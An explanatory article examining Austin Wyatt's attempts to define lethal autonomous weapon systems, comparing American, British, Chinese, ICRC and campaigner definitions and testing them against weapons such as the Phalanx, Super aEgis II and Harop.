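# Austin Wyatt on defining "killer robots" and lethal autonomous weapon systems

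## What is being defined, and what has Wyatt written about it?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can pick and attack targets by itself. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this basic description, but they disagree about the exact definition, which governments have argued over at the United Nations since 2014. Campaigners who want a ban call the weapons "killer robots". Austin Wyatt, an Australian political scientist who studies how new military technology spreads between countries, compared the rival definitions in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* (2020) and argued that the lack of an agreed definition was holding up any international response.

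One of the awkward cases is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that navies have used for decades. It is mounted on a warship and shoots down missiles shortly before they hit. It is a close-in weapon system, a class that the US Navy fielded in the 1980s, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). Wyatt explains in a doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion in Southeast Asia* (2020), that in automatic mode such guns scan for threats to the ship, alert a human supervisor when they detect one, and open fire unless the supervisor overrides them.

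Some naval guns fire without anyone aiming them or pulling a trigger, though they shoot at missiles rather than people and a sailor can stop them. Whether they count as killer robots depends on the definition. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), written by legal researchers, says such guns might well count as autonomous under the United States' definition. They would not meet the definition China proposed in 2018, which covers only weapons that nobody can switch off once they are running.

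### Critical functions, automation and the loop

Wyatt starts with what the weapon does by itself, focusing on its critical functions, the processes by which it selects, acquires, tracks and attacks a target. To select a target, the weapon searches its surroundings and chooses an object to hit. It then acquires the object by fixing its position well enough to aim, tracks it as it moves, and attacks. The Phalanx does all of this in a few seconds. A robot truck that finds its own way across a desert while a soldier fires its gun by remote control does none of this by itself, however well it navigates.

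Wyatt takes the list of critical functions from a 2014 expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross and ties it to the US military's "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. He considers the functions critical because they become the core of that chain once human supervision is gone. In a later chapter of the thesis, he also counts movement through the battlespace as a critical function, which would make a gun bolted to a deck look less autonomous than it does on the shorter list.

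A weapon can also complete its whole sequence without a person and still not be autonomous. A landmine, for example, goes off when something heavy enough presses on it. Wyatt calls weapons that react to a fixed stimulus in this way automatic or automated. Following the law professor Kenneth Anderson, he reserves "autonomous" for weapons that identify targets themselves, by interpreting sensor data and determining that an object is a target. This is much harder than reacting to a stimulus. Wyatt wrote in the thesis that software of the time could recognise a human being by shape, but could not infer from raised hands that the person was surrendering.

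The distinction is clear for landmines but quickly becomes less clear for more complex weapons. The Phalanx could be described either way, since an object flying fast towards a ship is also a stimulus, though a more complicated one than weight on a pressure plate. Wyatt admits that nobody has agreed where "highly automated" ends and "autonomous" begins, or how to measure it. The difficulty shows in his own account of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean machine-gun turret. He opens the thesis by presenting it as among the first weapons with effectively independent control over selecting and engaging human targets. Four chapters later, he cites it again but leaves open whether weapons like it are truly autonomous or merely highly automated.

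Wyatt's account of the remaining element, the part people play, builds on a scale that Human Rights Watch introduced. The scale sorts weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop. A person activates it, and it then has limited freedom to move or to engage set kinds of target within set geographic limits. Wyatt's example is MDARS-E, a US guard robot that patrolled fenced sites by itself. It warned intruders to turn back, and if they stayed, it could fire balls of tear gas at them while calling for human guards. After a year of trials at an army munitions depot in Nevada, the United States began using it to guard nuclear facilities in 2010.

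A supervised weapon has a human on the loop. It selects and attacks targets without waiting for a command, but a person watching it can interrupt or end the attack within a limited time. Wyatt puts close-in weapon systems in this category, along with the Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle that Russia sent to Syria in 2018. A fully autonomous weapon has the human out of the loop and performs its critical functions without supervision. When Wyatt wrote, no state had publicly acknowledged deploying one.

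Other people use these labels differently. "In the loop" often means that a person approves each shot, but in Wyatt's scheme it doesn't have to. Wyatt has three levels, while the Australian Army has four, according to evidence from the research organisation RAND Australia in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The Army's "automatic" level keeps a human in the loop, whereas Wyatt's standard example of an automatic weapon is a landmine, which has no human operator. RAND told the inquiry that the American, Chinese and British versions of the scale are similar, but that each "differs to some legally significant degree".

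Wyatt regards autonomy as a spectrum rather than a set of separate levels, and thinks it should be judged function by function. In his view, a human is always involved at some point, even if only in manufacturing the weapon or deciding to deploy it.

On this scale, the Phalanx is supervised rather than fully autonomous. The Australian campaign group SafeGround, in *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), uses "killer robots" to mean weapons that find and kill their targets "without meaningful human control". "Meaningful human control" refers to the demand that people keep real control over the use of force, and states have never agreed on what it requires. A supervisor who has a few seconds to cancel an attack has some control, but calling the weapon "supervised" does not show whether that control is meaningful.

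### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in late 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and held a first informal meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists mainly of diplomats, military officers and lawyers who speak for their governments. Campaigners and the Red Cross may attend and speak, but they don't take part in decisions.

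The GGE decides by consensus, so a text passes without a vote if no state objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but a single government can also block a text that every other government supports. The governments taking part include those building the weapons. Wyatt listed seven that were publicly developing autonomous military technology: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, India, Israel and South Korea. In 2026 the group did agree on what it calls a characterization of LAWS, a description rather than a legal definition.

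### A definition for measuring spread

Wyatt came to the definitions from studying what will happen in Southeast Asia when middle powers such as Indonesia and Singapore acquire autonomous weapons. This was the subject of his thesis, for which the Australian Catholic University awarded him a PhD in 2020. Major military inventions such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons have usually stayed with the great powers at first because they require enormous sums or rare knowledge. Autonomous weapons depend on software and sensors that civilian industry also makes, so Wyatt expected them to spread early to smaller states and unsettle the region.

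Testing such a prediction requires knowing what to count. Wyatt's theory depends on a "demonstration point", the moment when one state shows the world a working version of a new weapon and its rivals must decide how to respond. For the armed drone, he dates it to 7 October 2001, when an American Predator fired its first lethal missile, and he reports that the technology later spread to more than 80 states. Autonomy is harder to track than armed drones, whose owners can be identified, because it is a capability that may be built into a ship, a turret or a truck, and an observer often cannot tell from outside whether it is there. The spread of autonomous weapons began in the 1980s if close-in guns count, but under China's criteria it has not begun and probably never will. Wyatt needed a threshold between the two, and his thesis defines the demonstration point as the moment when a first mover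 shows it can deploy a platform that meets his working definition.

Wyatt had already published this definition in 2018 with Jai Galliott, a scholar of military ethics, in an article on military modernisation in Southeast Asia. It centres on whether a weapon platform can decide to fire without human supervision. Because poorer states might settle for less advanced weapons, the thesis also covers semi-autonomous and supervised ones.

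Wyatt was a research associate at the University of New South Wales in Canberra when *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* appeared in *Wild Blue Yonder*, an online journal of the US Air Force's Air University. Much of the article comes from his thesis, often word for word, but it has a different purpose. In the thesis, Wyatt declines to enter the debate over definitions and takes what he needs from it. The article aims to describe briefly what autonomous weapons are, to show why differences in how people define them matter, and to persuade the international community to work on "objective, commonly held, and function-based understandings of autonomy", where until then it had argued mainly about a ban. A tool that Wyatt made for tracking a technology thus becomes a starting point for regulating it. A treaty's definition has to match the weapons that states are prepared to restrict, so it can't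 be chosen just to make counting easier, as a researcher's can.

Wyatt chose definitions to compare based on whether they were "prominent", which he judged mostly by how often scholars cited them. He also considered whether the official statements issued after GGE meetings referred to them, and how much their authors had contributed to research on autonomous weapons or the spread of military technology. He relied on earlier surveys by Horowitz, the law professor Chris Jenks and the writer Ariel Conn as well.

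This is a reasonable way to find the definitions that people argue about, but it is not a systematic review. Wyatt reports no citation counts and sets no cut-off, so another researcher could not reproduce the selection. Counting citations also favours older definitions and those written in English, and considering an author's standing gives extra weight to Wyatt's own field. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, used a more clearly defined sample, the official definitions of states and of international organisations such as NATO and the Red Cross. They also concluded that the differences hinder agreement, which suggests that Wyatt's loose selection did not produce the finding.

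Wyatt used the three levels again in *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy* (2021), a paper he and Galliott wrote for the Australian Army. Routledge published his thesis as a book, *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion* (2022), with much the same chapters. He joined RAND Australia the same year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Austin Wyatt* page. RAND's *Austin Wyatt* page lists ten publications from 2024 to 2026, on defence budgeting, cooperation between allies and the adoption of robots. None has a title about defining autonomous weapons.

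Wyatt has returned to the question once with co-authors, as third of four authors on *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). They repeat the complaint from 2020 that autonomous weapons have no universally accepted definition, and that there is no benchmark for deciding objectively whether a given machine is a fully autonomous weapon. They also find it difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed. Their main proposal is that armies should think in terms of human command, where a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission and the machine works out how to carry it out, because they think close human control defeats the point of autonomy. They define an autonomous weapon by citing the US Department of Defense's directive rather than Wyatt's 2018 wording. They call the directive's definition the most commonly cited one, and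 observe that other countries have adopted similar definitions that differ in detail and scope.

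## How do states, campaigners and scholars define these weapons, and what does Wyatt object to?

Hepworth and colleagues cite the definition in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a set of rules that the Pentagon issued in November 2012 for its own weapons programmes. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This expressly includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, so a gun that selects incoming missiles itself is autonomous even if a sailor is supervising it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer is therefore semi-autonomous.

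Wyatt thinks a working definition should start from the Pentagon's, which he finds more realistic than the British and Chinese alternatives. But he objects that it is vague, citing the researcher Heather Roff, who found "select" and "engage" open to interpretation. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, quotes Roff asking whether the Pentagon means "detect" or "select". The directive's glossary partly answers this by defining selecting a target as determining that it is to be engaged, which is more than detecting it. But if a commander sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model in a certain valley, either the commander or the weapon could be said to have selected the tank it hits. The Pentagon settled this case only when it reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). A particular formation of tanks now counts as a specific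 target group, but a model of tank does not, so the weapon in the valley is autonomous.

Wyatt also misreports the American text as a definition of "fully autonomous" weapons. The word "fully" is not in the definition, which also covers supervised weapons, a category that Wyatt's own three levels separate from fully autonomous ones. He writes that no state had publicly acknowledged deploying a fully autonomous weapon, but if the American wording defined full autonomy, navies would have been deploying such weapons since the 1980s. He makes a smaller error in saying that the directive was due to expire at the end of 2017, as the original text gives an expiry date of 21 November 2022 (Department of Defense, 2012).

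The American definition is used to decide which projects need extra approval, not to ban any weapons. In 2012, this meant that three senior officials had to agree before development and again before the weapon entered service. The Pentagon exempted supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. Wyatt points out that the deputy secretary of defense could waive the extra review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

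The 2023 revision kept the core of the definition and extended the exemption to weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Michael Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) also saw no radical change, which was one reason it considered the policy inadequate. A larger revision may follow, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text.

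Two proposals for the rewrite relate to Wyatt's complaint about vagueness. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), the analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the definition to cover software that assigns targets to a whole force of drones, because people still read it as applying to the individual drone. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive permits this because it classifies a weapon partly by what its users intend it to do. Two identical machines can therefore fall into different classes, which is awkward for anyone who, like Wyatt, wants a standard based on function.

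### Britain and China

The British Ministry of Defence adopted a much more demanding definition in 2011. It said that an autonomous system could understand "higher level intent and direction", and that its individual actions might not be predictable. For example, a commander could tell such a machine to keep a road open and let it work out how. Wyatt objects that this seems to require a self-aware machine with something close to general intelligence. He adds that no state would want a weapon it could not predict, and that the definition takes no account of the weapons states are developing.

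Part of Wyatt's argument is now less convincing. A machine can act on a stated purpose without being aware of itself, and Bondar and Mande now say armed forces need weapons that can receive a goal and work out how to achieve it, though they report that nobody has fielded one that does the whole job alone. Wyatt, with Hepworth and colleagues, has since proposed commanding machines in much this way. But he is right that the British definition left out weapons that were already choosing their own targets. The campaign group Article 36, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, pointed out that Britain's assurance that it had no plans for autonomous weapons, as it defined them, "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on what it built.

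The ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine containing this wording, as the security researcher Tom Watts noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a parliamentary inquiry. He urged Britain to move closer to the American definition. British policy now focuses on human involvement, in terms that don't specify which weapons are autonomous. In 2022 the government said it opposed systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and military rules from 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

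China's proposal of April 2018 gave LAWS at least five characteristics:

- a payload large enough to kill;
- no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task";
- no way to stop the device once it has started;
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed human expectations.

Wyatt objects to every item on China's list. The first leaves out drones with non-lethal ammunition and, as he reads it, weapons designed mainly to hit vehicles or other munitions. The second doesn't specify whether a "task" is a single shot or an entire mission. The third excludes any weapon with an override, and he doubts that a state would deploy a weapon without one. The fourth adds little because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids weapons that cannot be used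 discriminately. The fifth ties the definition to a very advanced form of AI, a mistake he also finds in the British definition.

Wyatt objects mainly to how China used the list of five characteristics while becoming the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to endorse a ban on using LAWS. Campaigners at first saw the endorsement as a victory, but if a weapon must have all five characteristics to count, the ban would exclude almost everything in development, including China's own projects. Wyatt sees this as an example of a state using a definition to gain influence over the technology. He notes that China is a major exporter of drones, is modernising its forces in competition with the United States, and rejected a 2016 international ruling against it over the South China Sea.

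Wyatt is right about the effect, but the motive is harder to establish. A Chinese military definition from 2011, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, is much wider and covers weapons that use AI "to automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". China therefore already had a broader definition when it offered a narrower one in Geneva, which supports Wyatt's suspicion. But in 2016 France confined LAWS to machines with no link to the chain of command, and observed that none existed. The Dutch definition of 2017 requires that nobody can stop the attack after launch. A narrow definition alone is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Wyatt also describes the ban inconsistently, first as covering use and later as covering development and use. The difference matters because a ban on use alone would leave China free to build even the few weapons that fit its Geneva definition.

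In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, China kept the five characteristics and used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It classified weapons that people can suspend at any time as "acceptable".

### "Killer robots"

To represent campaigners, Wyatt uses a 2019 definition from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. It equates killer robots with fully autonomous weapons, which operate "without meaningful human control". Under this definition, the weapon itself determines where and how it is used, against what or whom, and with what effects.

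Wyatt considers this typical of the main non-governmental organisations, and attributes the similarity to their shared membership of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He counts the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) among the members, apparently by mistake, and cites no source. The Campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations, while the ICRC is a neutral body mandated by states under the Geneva Conventions, and it argues its own position. In June 2026 the ICRC wrote that it wanted to end the use of the worst kinds of autonomous weapon, not to ban every one. The Campaign has moved in the same direction since Wyatt wrote, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) asks for a treaty to "regulate" the weapons.

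Wyatt first objects to the emphasis on killing. He thinks the deliberately harsh name "killer robot" distracts from the rapid progress of systems whose main purpose is not lethal. He cites the defence analyst Ajey Lele, who argues that no definition based on lethality can be foolproof, because whether a system is lethal sometimes depends on why someone deploys it. The legal scholar Heather Harrison Dinniss likewise gives more weight to the purpose of the deployment, the justification for the target and the user's intention than to the nature of the weapon. Wyatt's own examples are decision aids for commanders, cyber warfare software and robot supply vehicles, which could all contribute to someone's death but would not be covered by a ban on killer robots.

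This objection works better against the name than against the definition. Apart from the word "killer", Reaching Critical Will's text does not require that anyone die, and "what or whom" covers objects as well as people. It would also be strange to expect a weapons treaty to cover a supply truck. The decision aids are a better example, and Bondar and Mande's argument about targeting software has made it more pressing.

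Wyatt's second objection is to the word "fully", because he doesn't believe that anyone can easily identify, separate and measure full autonomy. Jenks describes autonomy as a capability of a larger system that combines human and machine abilities, so the machine's freedom is always limited by how people work with it. Horowitz compares AI to the combustion engine, not the aircraft carrier, because it is a technology that goes into many weapons rather than a distinct weapon. Wyatt concludes that the useful question is how far a system controls its critical functions without people. He gives Reaching Critical Will some credit because its list of what the weapon decides for itself is a step towards asking that question.

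The ICRC went further in that direction. Its 2016 definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and does not require full autonomy. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. An ICRC position paper (2026) uses wording close to the Pentagon's, covering weapons that "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets".

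### Meaningful human control

Campaigners care most about the last element of their definition, which concerns "meaningful human control". Article 36 coined the phrase, and Wyatt describes it as a response to the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. In a paper for the 2016 expert meeting in Geneva, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 listed what such control requires. As Conn summarises it, the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, the user must have accurate information, and people must be able to act and intervene in time and keep control during attacks.

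Their case rests on a commander's duty, in each attack, to take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Roff argues that a person cannot pass a moral obligation to a machine that is not a moral agent, so human control has to reach the individual attack. This is also why Roff dislikes talk of keeping a human "in the loop". Someone always chooses to use a weapon, so every weapon would pass a test that required only some human involvement. For the same reason, Wyatt's observation that a human is always involved at some stage is true but cannot separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

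Wyatt replies that nobody agrees on where meaningful control ends or how to maintain it. He gives the example of the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, who thought a police weapon would remain under meaningful human control if a person had authorised the specific target and the specific use of force, even if the weapon did not fire straight away. Roff and Moyes also want people to be able to intervene in time, which a weapon acting on an old authorisation might not allow. All three are sympathetic to the standard, yet they would judge the same weapon differently. Wyatt also cites the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who objects that people accept the phrase "meaningful human control" uncritically and examines how it would fit with humanitarian law and states' differing domestic laws.

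Wyatt also draws a warning from Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was tracking the aircraft, the crew mistook it for an attacking fighter, and the captain authorised the missiles. Following Crootof, Wyatt concludes that human control requires robust verification procedures and thorough training, because supervisors will otherwise overestimate what their machine can do and act on that belief.

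The case supports only part of that lesson. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that crew members under stress had reported a climbing aircraft as descending. The crew erred even though the machine's data were right, which shows that a human decision can be a poor safeguard, but not that the crew trusted the machine too much. Watts offers better evidence of misplaced trust. As air defence crews have turned from active controllers into passive supervisors, some appear to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was choosing its targets. Both findings count against the idea that a weapon is under control whenever a person approves the shot or can cancel it, but not against Roff and Moyes's stricter standard, which already requires accurate information and time to act.

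The ICRC has found a way to rely less on the phrase "human control". In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it argued that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) asks states to keep the draft's requirement of human judgement and control, along with the practical measures that specify it. It also asks for two rules about targets, one of which would prohibit LAWS that people set off by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at serious risk.

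The other rule would allow LAWS to target only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it, whereas a tank remains a military object. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text contained this restriction, but the latest one did not. Both rules would be easier to apply than a standard of control, because an inspector can check a weapon's target profile without first deciding how autonomous the weapon is.

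### The Phalanx under four definitions

The Phalanx shows how far apart the definitions are. The table assumes that its crew has put it in automatic mode.

| Definition | Does it catch the Phalanx? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 and 2023 | Yes | It selects and engages missiles without further input, and an override makes no difference |
| Britain, 2011 | No | It cannot understand a commander's wider intent |
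| China, 2018 | No | The crew can stop it, and it neither learns nor attacks regardless of target |
| ICRC, 2016 | Yes | It searches for, tracks and attacks missiles without human intervention |

British doctrine, which the ministry has since withdrawn, described the Phalanx as "automated", according to Watts. Under the Pentagon's definition, the same gun on an American ship is an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't need senior review because the Pentagon exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships. The ICRC's two proposed rules would not prohibit the gun as long as it fires only at missiles. Wyatt is right to worry about definitions so narrow that a ban on LAWS would prohibit nothing. The American and ICRC definitions avoid this problem by covering many weapons, with separate rules for which ones are acceptable.

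It is unclear how Reaching Critical Will's definition applies to the gun. By Roff and Moyes's criteria, the gun's narrow and fairly predictable task counts in its favour, but the short time for cancelling an attack counts against it. There is no agreement on how predictable a weapon must be to make up for so little time.

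## Which definition does Wyatt favour, and where does it draw the line?

Wyatt defines a fully autonomous LAWS as a "weapon delivery platform" that can analyse its environment independently and "make an active decision whether to fire without human supervision or guidance". The wording comes from the 2018 article with Galliott and reappears in the thesis and *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*. This definition excludes the Phalanx, because a sailor supervises the gun and can stop it.

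A platform is a reusable carrier of weapons, such as an armed vehicle, ship or aircraft. The term excludes munitions such as missiles, which destroy themselves when they strike. It also excludes software that would replace people in planning military action. Because munitions are expendable, Wyatt sees little benefit in making them autonomous when supervised ones would do. Handing planning to software would remove humans from strategy, and he doubts that Southeast Asian governments would accept the risk. The 2018 article was also about platforms. It argued that the regional association ASEAN had an opportunity to control the spread of unmanned platforms, according to the University of Oxford's summary, *Closing the Capability Gap*. In 2020 Wyatt added that he wanted a definition on which both states developing these weapons and states likely to import them could base technical standards.

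The "active decision" comes from Anderson's distinction between working out that an object is a target and reacting to a stimulus. Crootof instead stresses the weapon's ability to draw conclusions from the information it gathers, and Horowitz its ability to select a target that no operator selected beforehand. Wyatt's definition mentions analysis and firing but not selection. This is odd, because he argues in the thesis that the scrutiny scholars give to a machine's decision to pull the trigger "reflects a misunderstanding of the issues", and that autonomous weapons are distinctive because they identify targets themselves. The phrase about analysing the environment presumably has to cover target identification.

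The final condition rules out any weapon that a person is supervising or guiding. Guiding is broader than supervising, since a soldier who points out a target has guided the weapon even without watching what it does next. Wyatt doesn't always apply this condition. In one scenario in the thesis, a squad of US Marines comes under sniper fire from an apartment block. A marine marks the sniper as a target through the cameras of an armed robot vehicle, which then tracks the sniper from window to window and can fire more accurately than a person under attack. Wyatt calls the robot a "human-directed LAWS", but under his own definition a weapon directed by a human is not a LAWS.

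Wyatt offers this definition tentatively. In the thesis he adopts it "for the purposes of analysis", and in the article he presents it as "an early example" of a working definition, saying it would be hubristic to attempt an authoritative one while states are still arguing.

### Function by function

Wyatt's definition rests on his view of autonomy as a spectrum, which his thesis applies by assessing each of a weapon's functions separately. He found movement the most advanced. Even hobby drones could follow waypoints and avoid obstacles, although ground vehicles had more difficulty because their surroundings are more crowded and change faster. Engagement was also feasible, since a machine could track and hit a target once a person had designated it. Identification was less advanced. Software recognised vehicles and buildings fairly well, but it could not reliably tell one person from another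 in real time during a battle. A machine might therefore move and fire by itself but still depend on people to identify its targets. Wyatt concluded that nobody could yet reliably deploy a weapon that met his definition.

No weapons were in the fully autonomous category when Wyatt wrote, and he expected that to change unevenly across land, sea and air. In his thesis, he assumes that no state will completely remove people from the decision to use lethal force, at least on land. He expected ground robots to mostly keep a human on the loop, and systems at sea and in the air to come closer to the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

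If that is right, robot tanks and sentry guns will rarely count as fully autonomous under Wyatt's definition, and most of the weapons that do will be ships, submarines and aircraft. Even those may be few, because his definition, unlike the American one, excludes weapons that a person can override. If an uncrewed ship chose its own targets but an officer ashore could stop it, the Pentagon would class it as autonomous and Wyatt would class it as supervised. A ban based on his definition could therefore fail to cover most of the machines he expected armies to buy.

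### Four weapons, from landmine to Harop

A landmine meets only one part of Wyatt's definition, the absence of supervision. It carries no reusable weapon and analyses nothing. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), however, counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with the sharpened stakes hidden in pits during the Vietnam War. In the same article, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn complains that the term covers "an incredibly broad scale of different things". Wyatt's definition narrows that range by requiring a decision, which excludes mines and stakes.

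MDARS-E, the American guard robot, is harder to classify. Wyatt calls it semi-autonomous but doesn't specify whether the robot or a guard decided when to fire its tear-gas balls. The label fits if a guard decided. But if the robot fired by itself while the guards were still on their way, it was a reusable platform that analysed its surroundings and decided to shoot without supervision. Only its patrol limits and non-lethal ammunition would then distinguish it from a fully autonomous LAWS, and the definition sets no condition about patrol limits.

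The problem with Wyatt's categories is that they use two different criteria. He classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if there are limits on what it may do, and as supervised if someone is watching it. He writes that a semi-autonomous weapon "operates without direct human control within its pre-defined boundaries". It may therefore have less human attention when it fires than a supervised weapon, which is supposed to be more autonomous. Wyatt is also inconsistent about Russia's Uran-9. He lists the vehicle as supervised, meaning that it can attack without waiting for a command, but writes later in the same chapter that a human operator has to authorise firing.

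The Super aEgis II turret can belong to any of the three categories, depending on its settings. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in its 2017 survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the manufacturer, DODAAM, designed the gun to detect, warn and shoot people without human involvement. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company introduced three modes. In the first, an operator types a password to unlock the gun and then gives the command to fire. In the second, the gun acts by itself, but an operator can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. DODAAM told researchers that every customer had chosen the mode that requires a password.

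Wyatt's definition depends on what a platform "is able to" do, so the unsupervised mode should count even if no customer uses it. That fits a standard based on function, but an inspector would have to examine the software as well as watch the gun operate, and a software update could change whether the same turret meets the definition.

It is less clear whether the turret makes an "active decision". According to SIPRI, sentry guns of this kind recognise people chiefly by heat and movement, and cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That looks more like responding to a complicated stimulus than making a judgement. Wyatt says the Super aEgis II can distinguish between uniforms, which would make a better case for autonomy, but SIPRI reported this only as a software update in development. The update may have been released by 2020, but Wyatt cites no evidence that it was. His thesis also opens by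 describing the gun as guarding the Demilitarised Zone between the two Koreas. SIPRI, whose survey he cites elsewhere, found that South Korea had never fielded it there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons in the zone. The known customers were Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used it to protect air bases and other sites.

The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area in search of a target and then dives into it. In its autonomous mode, it flies to an area its users have chosen and switches on a seeker that looks for enemy radars. It may rank the targets it finds by preprogrammed rules, and it attacks without human approval. In its other mode, an operator watches through its cameras and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in April 2016, when its Harops hit six Armenian targets,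 including a bus full of volunteers.

The Harop resembles Wyatt's supervised weapons when an operator is watching it. In autonomous mode it has no supervisor, and it does more to find and choose a target than a sentry gun responding to body heat. It still falls outside his definition, and strictly outside all three of his categories, because it is a munition and he presents the categories as types of platform. If he included munitions, the Harop would fit his description of a semi-autonomous weapon almost exactly, since people launch it against a set kind of target within set geographic limits. That would put a weapon that hunts and attacks by itself in the least autonomous of his three categories.

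### What the platform rule leaves out

The boundary between platform and munition is not always clear. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find nothing to attack, but SIPRI found that some of the larger ones may be able to return to base. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* mentions some that can land and refuel for another flight, so they are as reusable as any drone until they attack.

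Leaving munitions out is a particular problem for Wyatt because he wants to track how autonomous weapons spread. Israel developed the Harop's predecessor, the Harpy, after its 1982 war in Lebanon and exported it and similar weapons to many countries. The Harpy has no mode in which a person approves the attack after launch. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, report that people often describe it as an autonomous weapon, though it is unclear whether anyone has used it autonomously in combat. Counting munitions could therefore put Wyatt's demonstration point decades in the past, and his platform rule keeps it in the future only by excluding one of the few candidates with an export record.

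He had some grounds for the rule in 2018. SIPRI had found only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets by themselves, all of them Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started developing such weapons and then cancelled the work, partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. Even in 2023, Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertised most loitering munitions as requiring a person to authorise the strike.

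The economic argument has held up less well. Wyatt saw expendability as a reason not to invest in autonomous munitions, but it is also part of their appeal, because an army can send them where it would not risk a more valuable aircraft. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types of loitering munition, which at least 16 states had acquired, and found that their use had already reduced people's control over particular attacks. They want a treaty on autonomous weapons to cover loitering munitions explicitly. SafeGround cites many reports that both sides in Ukraine use loitering munitions with autonomous functions.

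Evidence that any of these weapons has attacked without human involvement is still thin. A United Nations report raised the possibility that a drone did so in Libya in 2020, but Undark notes that this is hard to prove. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* identifies the drone as the Kargu-2, which Bode and Watts class as a loitering munition. If the allegation is true, Wyatt's definition would exclude what may have been the first modern weapon to attack people autonomously. The Strategist also mentions reports that Ukraine used Saker Scout quadcopters in limited strikes on Russian forces without human oversight. Under Wyatt's definition, whether such a quadcopter counts would depend on whether it dropped a bomb and flew home or blew itself up on the target, though this would make no difference to the soldiers attacked or to whether a person chose them as targets.

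In a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Liu (2025) warns that the choice of definition could determine whether regulation covers weapons already held by states in Southeast Asia, the region Wyatt studies. Only four of those states take part in the GGE, so most have no direct say in that choice.

### Wyatt's objections turned on his own wording

Wyatt's own definition has some of the faults he finds in others. He criticises Reaching Critical Will for focusing on "full" autonomy, which he considers hard to isolate and measure, yet his definition begins "a fully autonomous". He also objects that demands for higher-level autonomy exclude the many human-supervised weapons already in service or development, but his supervision condition excludes them too, though this exclusion is milder than China's.

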